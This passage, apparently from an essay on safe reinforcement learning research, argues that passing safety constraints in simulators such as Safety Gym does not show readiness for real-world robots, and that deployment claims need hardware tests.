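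The most consequential error is to treat compliance in simulation as readiness for use. Papers usually imply this through their framing, by opening with self-driving cars and surgical robots and then testing a simulated point among circles. Few authors would say outright that a Safety Gym score qualifies a robot to work near people. Authors can fairly say that such examples explain why the topic matters, that hardware tests are expensive, and that simulation is a sensible first filter. But simulation can let bad agents through, as it did with domain randomisation in As and colleagues' tests. Simulated results alone can show that a method is worth testing on hardware, but claims about using it should wait until someone has done that test.
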